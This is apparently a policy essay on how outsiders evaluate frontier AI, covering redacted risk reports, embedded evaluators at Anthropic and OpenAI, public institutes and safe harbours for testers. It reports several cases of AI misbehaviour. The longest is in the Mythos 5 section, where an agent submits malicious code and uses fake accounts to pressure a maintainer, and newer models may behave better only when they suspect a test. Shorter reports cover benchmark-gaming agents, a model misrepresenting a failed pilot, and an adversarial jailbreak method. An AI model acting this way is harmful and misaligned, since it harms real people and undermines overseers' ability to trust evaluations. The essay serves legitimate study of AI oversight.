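How far a reader should move towards METR's view then depends mostly on how much they trust METR. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After reading the report, they should raise the chance to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.18), or 64%. A more sceptical reader who also starts at 40%, but puts those two figures at 60% and 50%, should move only to 44%. If both readers could see the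 evidence, they could argue about Anthropic instead of about METR's reliability.

Even readers who trust METR's honesty can't be sure its conclusion about Anthropic was right. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and readers can't judge whether the minority had the better argument.

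A developer could also redact selectively. If it removed only the evidence of acceleration, the rest of the report would look reassuring. METR had some protection against this because it could publish its highest-level conclusions, which reflected everything it had seen. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that disclosure, readers might have mistaken the benchmark trend for the whole case.

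People will use a conclusion like this even if they can't check it. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted report when estimating that Anthropic's researchers might now be working about ten times as fast. That roughly matched the staff's average estimate of 12 times, but the staff gave their estimates through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match is at best weak support for METR's view of the cause.

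Some claims about AI are far easier to check. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone can download the proofs and have a computer verify them in minutes, without access to the model. The proofs don't show how many attempts failed or how much people helped, so outsiders still need the developer's records to judge how reliably the model can solve such problems.

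### Why developers withhold evidence

Anthropic says it doesn't publish all of its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access instead. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they also accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

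The worry about security is reasonable because every evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

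Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. They protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and they may also avoid adding to a race that its chief executive wants to slow. Both motives could be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

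A better test is what a rival would learn from each item. A description of a new training method could save a competitor months of work. A rounded figure for how quickly algorithms had improved would reveal much less, though it might still encourage a competitor to invest more in that research. Delaying the publication of some figures would also make them less useful to rivals.

Anthropic's public risk report in August omitted some information that would have been of little use to competitors because it revealed nothing about how to train a model. According to Brinsa, the private version included the view that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

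The risk of helping rivals is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from people who don't build models and can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

An evaluator who sees the redacted material can at least tell readers whether the redactions seem justified. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed all five redactions and thought that disclosing each one would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. In November METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement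 "much more than would be ideal".

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of a developer's openness, because a developer that shows evaluators nothing sensitive has nothing to redact. In October, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had worked only from its internal risk report. It redacted a great deal in November, after METR had seen much more.

A list of redactions also leaves out evidence that the evaluator never received. Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Readers know about the cancelled check because METR disclosed it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

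## Does placing evaluators inside the company solve the problem?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems under an access agreement, and can ask for things that the developer wouldn't have thought to send or wouldn't have wanted to. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, and both have since done so, on quite different terms.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on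 the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo stood to gain work from embedding, but its point about timing is still right.

### The September promises

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

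Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's September 18 open letter. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have done the most to act on the idea.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since an intern and a head of security are both employees. The Forum's letter asks for the access of "highly privileged employees", meaning the systems, data, tools and rooms open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It also calls for evaluators to be able to speak to employees one-on-one, go straight to the company's board, and investigate incidents of real-world harm. The letter treats embedding as an addition to wider public scrutiny. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but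 also people at METR and Transluce, who would do some of the embedded evaluation.

Anthropic says it has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker, and a company could arguably keep it by hiring one outside firm. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

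### What Anthropic has put in place

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

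Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are clearly better than those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out five days after the announcement but under an older arrangement that included a veto.

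The narrow categories are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions in November, when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR described the company's right to redact as covering "any non-public information". However, METR published that assessment only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so older terms may have applied. A later report that clearly falls under the new terms would better show whether Anthropic still redacts as heavily.

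Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture fits poorly with the Forum's standard, which rules out evaluators with other significant business with AI companies. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell AI services together and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture might still pass Anthropic's own test of whether an evaluator depends on the company financially, because Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year.

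### What OpenAI's pilot allows

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Each has a separate subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Material it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), training data, monitoring records |
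| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings, studied with Goodfire's software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |

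METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

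The next table compares the pilot with the Forum's letter. The terms differ between assessors and come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's statements.

| | The Forum's letter | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No condition | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Models, incidents, training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | One subject per assessor |
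| Payment | Nothing that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing. METR takes no developer's fees |
| Approval of staff | No condition | OpenAI approves each Transluce evaluator |
| Contact with employees | Candid, direct and one-on-one | Apollo: pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Time-limited, to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | Apollo: confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: any non-public information |
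| Disputes | Direct line to the board | Transluce: OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee, or the committee directly |
| Results barred from publication | None beyond redactions | Apollo: unconfirmed statements by employees. Transluce: results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious departure from the Forum's conditions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives its users, Transluce can tell OpenAI and the board committee but can't publish the result, even though risks inside the company are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

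Apollo's rule on employees' statements is easier to defend. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

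The pilot also improves on some of OpenAI's earlier contracts. In the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, one type of assessor needed written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control apart from the two restrictions in the table, and will report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. The committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, will get Transluce's findings unredacted. It has authority over the company's executives, but the public will have to trust it to act.

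### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. A pre-approved list of employees is a poor way to find people who can do this, because whoever draws it up has the same blind spots as the company.

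OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her description could be accurate even though Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on plans for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

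Reading staff messages on Slack would help an evaluator discover problems that nobody had reported, but employees who know that outsiders are reading may move their frank conversations elsewhere. An evaluator could still get much of the benefit by searching messages about a particular incident, under rules that protect unrelated private conversations.

Apollo was complaining by early December that the pilot had shrunk. It had planned to test four claims: that training doesn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays that narrow, a clean result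 would be evidence mostly for the first claim, and for only one model. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

Apollo had said from the start that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that agreement, the public might have learned of the dispute only from the final report, or never.

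### The three fired researchers

Before the pilot began, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they then said they feared the company was retreating from its pledge on embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the pilot, Korbak called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

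Koch (2026), an advocate for AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the dangers of self-policing. The firings would be strong evidence of those dangers if OpenAI fired the three researchers for helping evaluators or pressing for more access. The researchers' fears about the pledge don't show that it did, and former employees may be harsh judges of a company that fired them. OpenAI defends the pilot as a first phase that will deepen, but that doesn't explain the dismissals either. Korbak's prediction about access can still be judged separately from the reasons for the firings, and the terms of the pilot have largely confirmed it.

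The episode also points to a gap in the Forum's letter, which asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors without OpenAI's knowledge. An employee who has just seen three colleagues fired might reasonably keep quiet, whatever the real reason for the firings.

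### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results of this access useful. Arguments about Slack and laptops can easily obscure the difference between access and evidence. Access gives evaluators permission to look, but what they find is evidence only if it would have turned out differently had the developer's claim been false.

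Suppose a company says that its agents never try to disable their monitoring, when they actually try once in every 10,000 runs. If the agents do a million runs a month, that means 100 attempts a month. An embedded evaluator who reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random would find no attempts about 74% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence for the company's claim. With 30,000 transcripts, the evaluator would miss the behaviour only about 5% of the time.

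If the company chooses the transcripts, even 30,000 clean ones would not be reliable evidence about the rest. Software can search far more transcripts than people can read, but the evaluator has to show that the search would have found the behaviour, perhaps by planting known examples and counting how many the software finds.

Evaluators can also be given more material than they can use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would be hard for six visitors to provide. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the October EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside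 access. Tests are especially hard to repeat here because nobody outside the company can rerun them once the evaluators hand back their laptops.

The model may behave differently for insiders, too. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models change their behavior depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. An evaluator who tests a model inside OpenAI, with OpenAI's tools, may therefore see slightly more cautious behavior than a customer would. Records of ordinary use partly address this problem, and embedded evaluators can get them more easily. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautions that sampling such records doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

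### Would embedded evaluators grow lenient?

Chiodo also worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Banking offers some support for this. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, led a confidential review, later made public, of the New York Federal Reserve's supervision before the financial crisis. It found a culture too deferential to the banks, even though the examiners had government jobs and the banks could not fire them. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

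Embedded AI evaluators have that problem and also need the company to invite them back. Suppose a developer renews an evaluator's access 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. An evaluator who always writes mild reports can expect nine more assessments on average, while one who always writes harsh reports can expect one and a half. This difference could lead even evaluators who care only about safety to soften their reports, because nine more chances to catch something dangerous look better than one or two. But the extra chances are worth little if the evaluator plays down what it finds to get them.

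Transluce will face a similar choice in January, when it has to write up its six weeks while the terms of the larger assessment may still be unsettled. Apollo gives some reason for optimism, because it publicly criticised OpenAI with most of its four months still to run. But complaining about access is probably safer than reporting that a company's most important model is dangerous, and no embedded evaluator has yet had to make such a report.

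### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, stations its own inspectors at commercial plants, usually at least two to a site. A long-standing federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give them free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Altman's phrase therefore describes access that nuclear operators already have to provide by law. The regulation also forbids plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is present, unless the inspector asks them to.

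The important difference is that the NRC employs the inspectors. Nuclear industry fees fund most of its budget, but a plant's owner can't pick its inspector, narrow the inspection or decline to renew it. The NRC also limits how long an inspector stays at one site, traditionally to seven years, partly to prevent the kind of friendship Chiodo describes. Federal law prohibits retaliation against nuclear workers who report safety concerns, and they can approach an inspector without telling their manager.

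The NRC also has the legal power to act on what its inspectors find. The inspectors write up violations, most of their reports become public, and the agency can fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming at an AI company can tell its executives, perhaps its board and, after redactions, the public, but none of them has to act on it. Legislators have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make the arrangement more like the NRC's.

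Even so, the nuclear system has failed badly at least once. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and resident inspectors had been at the plant all that time. The NRC had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the owner the cost.

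Nuclear inspectors can check a plant against its licence and detailed technical requirements. If a pump doesn't deliver the required flow, the owner has broken a rule, and the inspector's opinion of the owner hardly matters. Evaluators at AI companies mostly have to work from the developer's own safety cases or decide for themselves what counts as safe enough, so friendliness or the hope of being invited back can more easily affect their conclusions.

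## What can universities, nonprofits and governments test on their own?

Anyone who can pay for an account can test a frontier model once it goes on sale, while an embedded evaluator needs an invitation from the developer. Studying how a model works inside requires access to its weights. Testing it before release requires the developer's cooperation, which governments are better placed to get than universities or nonprofits.

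### Released models

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results on the points it would use to judge an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, which they count as a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

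In November, Epoch AI published another round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model met the employee standard on any task. The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone choosing between them on the index alone would have missed the 17-point difference on this kind of work.

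Benchmarks tend to use tasks that software can grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI's tasks also require judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An automated grader could easily have missed that mistake.

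The sample of 11 tasks is small, though. If the gap between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the average gap would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. No model passed any task partly because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. People judging whether software can do their own jobs may also mark strictly, but that would lower every model's score, so it matters less for comparing them.

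The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on freelance projects. Human graders compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as complete only if a client would accept the result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the total as 240 projects worth $144,000. The best agent originally completed six of them (2.5%). In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 completed 38 (15.8%). The newer models also had better scaffolds (the software around them), which may explain some of the rise.

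If Epoch AI scored its tasks in the same all-or-nothing way, every model would get zero. A developer could therefore quote 82% and a sceptic zero for the same work.

Universities run tests like these too. Researchers at Princeton maintain the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models and scaffolds and reports what each run cost. For a 2025 paper, Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, using nine models, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. Giving a model more time to reason lowered its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The researchers also found in the logs that some agents had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. They published the logs, so others can check how the agents got their scores.

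A project like this needs no permission from a developer to publish, and a decent research grant could cover the $40,000. But it can test only what customers can buy. The researchers can't switch off the safeguards, usually can't read a closed model's full reasoning, and can't report anything until the model is in use.

### What open weights add

A researcher who has a model's weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, examine its internal workings, and keep an exact copy so that somebody else can repeat the experiment years later.

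On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. Testing an open model can therefore give a rough idea of what attackers will soon be able to run on their own machines, but it's a poor guide to the limits of the newest closed model.

Methods developed on open models carry over to closed models better than the measured results do. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of gibberish that made a model ignore its safeguards, then tried the strings on closed models. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 almost 90% of the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Testing on open models had revealed a real kind of weakness, but it did not show how vulnerable each closed model was.

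Public computing programmes can help researchers get the expensive hardware that the largest open models need. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has more than 5,000 advanced chips for researchers. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives academics computing time, data and access to models. But companies supplied some of the pilot's resources. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

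Groups that use a public supercomputer still depend on developers to test closed models such as Claude or GPT, because they can't run those models without the weights. They have to buy access or accept credits. A public programme would probably do better to buy access at list price, since the developer would then have no say in who received it.

### Shared records of other people's tests

Outsiders can also learn from existing results if they can compare them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores in one place and is meant to show how each was produced. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

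The system specifies what each score measures and who reported it. For example, it expands "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" into an accuracy score on the advanced section of MATH-500, a shortened version of the MATH benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see whether a rival's "MATH score" refers to the same questions. The cards also show which settings are missing, such as the prompt or the token limit, and whether the score came from the developer or someone else.

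Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the database's entries lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. For results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of those details and developers supplied none. The original documents may contain some details that the database lacks, but this is still a poor record for developers, who know exactly how they ran their tests.

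In the database, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. The database includes thousands of models, many of which few people have any reason to retest, so the share for the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic could be much lower. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, and people may be more likely to retest a score that looks suspicious.

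The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, grades companies on what they disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing, risks and use. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed many of the items. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

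A high score means that a company has answered the questions, and the index doesn't check whether the answers are right. A high score is also easier to get for a company with little to hide than for one whose methods competitors would want to copy. But the index can show outsiders what information they lack, and once IBM has disclosed something, other companies find it harder to claim that disclosing it is impossible.

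### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Even a paying customer may not be free to run every test. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, but a researcher who wants to know whether those measures work has to try bypassing them. The company can close the researcher's account and may be able to sue.

This has happened to at least one tester. Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned a second one that Southen opened to continue. Most researchers never face anything like this, but the risk might still lead a university's lawyers to advise against a project, and nobody counts the studies dropped for this reason.

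In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing a model, provided they act in good faith, responsibly report what they find and avoid harming anyone. Universities or another independent body could vouch for researchers, so that a company couldn't limit the protection to researchers it favors.

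The risk that a few criminals will pose as researchers seems a weak reason to leave every honest tester unprotected. Vouching for people in advance and judging them on what they did with the results would help. A company could also keep its right to act against anyone who caused real damage.

American law only partly protects independent testers. Since 2022 federal prosecutors have had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but the policy doesn't bind companies, and testing a model for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such testing, partly because it thought companies' terms and account suspensions were the real obstacle.

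A safe harbour would do nothing for tests of unreleased models, because no customer has an account to lose.

### The public institutes

Governments have set up their own bodies to test frontier models. The three best known differ greatly in money and power.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | About €9 million for outside technical help, within a larger budget |
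| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal powers over models on the EU market |
| Published work | Evaluations, research and an incident report | Tests of American and Chinese models | Mainly rules and guidance |

AISI's budget is large for an evaluator but tiny compared with OpenAI's research and development spending. The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can demand information from a developer, evaluate the developer's models without its consent and fine it. The office gained those enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to build a record of published tests.

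The American centre, known as CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and, together with the British institute, published tests of one model from each company. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them weaker than American ones and easier to hijack. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, CAISI didn't need the company's permission, and others could repeat much of the work.

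In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That would be enough time for one round of testing as deep as AISI's, but perhaps not for a second round after the developer had fixed a problem. The order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

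One reason is that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its most advanced models. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. According to Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan, the order followed a report that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to help find software flaws, which Anthropic disputed. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

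A developer that saw this happen might not regard the next request for access as voluntary. Outside researchers in the middle of studying those models also lost access to them for almost three weeks.

By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The US government may therefore know much more than before about unreleased models while the public learns nothing. Some results, such as a working method of attack, need to stay secret, but the list of participating companies and a description of the kinds of tests would give an attacker little help.

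### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

The British institute has been more open, even about a test that went badly wrong. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

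The report, which AISI published on August 4, was embarrassing for AISI as well as for Anthropic. The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's security team noticed it only on July 28, through a general alert about unusual traffic. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed for the test, that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that errors in some prompts had made the intended task look impossible.

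*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined why the model had done it. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. AISI's investigators wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the model.

The researchers used compaction, in which software summarizes a model's earlier work so that the model can continue a long task. They took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue on a simulated internet. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate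 could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The investigators also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether this was a peculiarity of one model.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
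| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model attacks 60% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test 95% of the time, its measured rate falls to 3%, even though it would still attack 60% of the time when it suspected nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from this suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

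GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have done things that it wouldn't do on the real internet.

The investigation depended heavily on developers. They let AISI read the models' full reasoning and switch off the filters, but AISI didn't have enough information about training to explain the behaviour with confidence. AISI also ran the scenarios with its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic created, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to direct them. This doesn't seem to have biased the results in Anthropic's favour, since its model came out worst.

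Publishing these findings is good evidence that AISI is willing to embarrass a company it relies on, but weaker evidence that it would publish a worrying result nobody else knew about. In this case it had to notify GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the affected users, so the findings might well have come out anyway. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review, so AISI's won't be the only account of its mistake.

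### What public bodies depend on

AISI has no legal right to access unreleased models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet done so for AISI. Cooperation has improved a great deal since then, but a developer could still end it, as staff at both AISI and METR know.

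Public bodies also answer to politicians. In February 2025 the British government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof of American dominance. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but it gives readers a reason to ask whether CAISI would publish an equally detailed report if a Chinese model won.

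A government may also want something from the companies it tests. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their products in public services, and it hopes for their investment. AISI is part of the department responsible for attracting AI companies. A law that guaranteed the institute's access and its right to publish would reduce this conflict of interest, though ministers would still control its budget.

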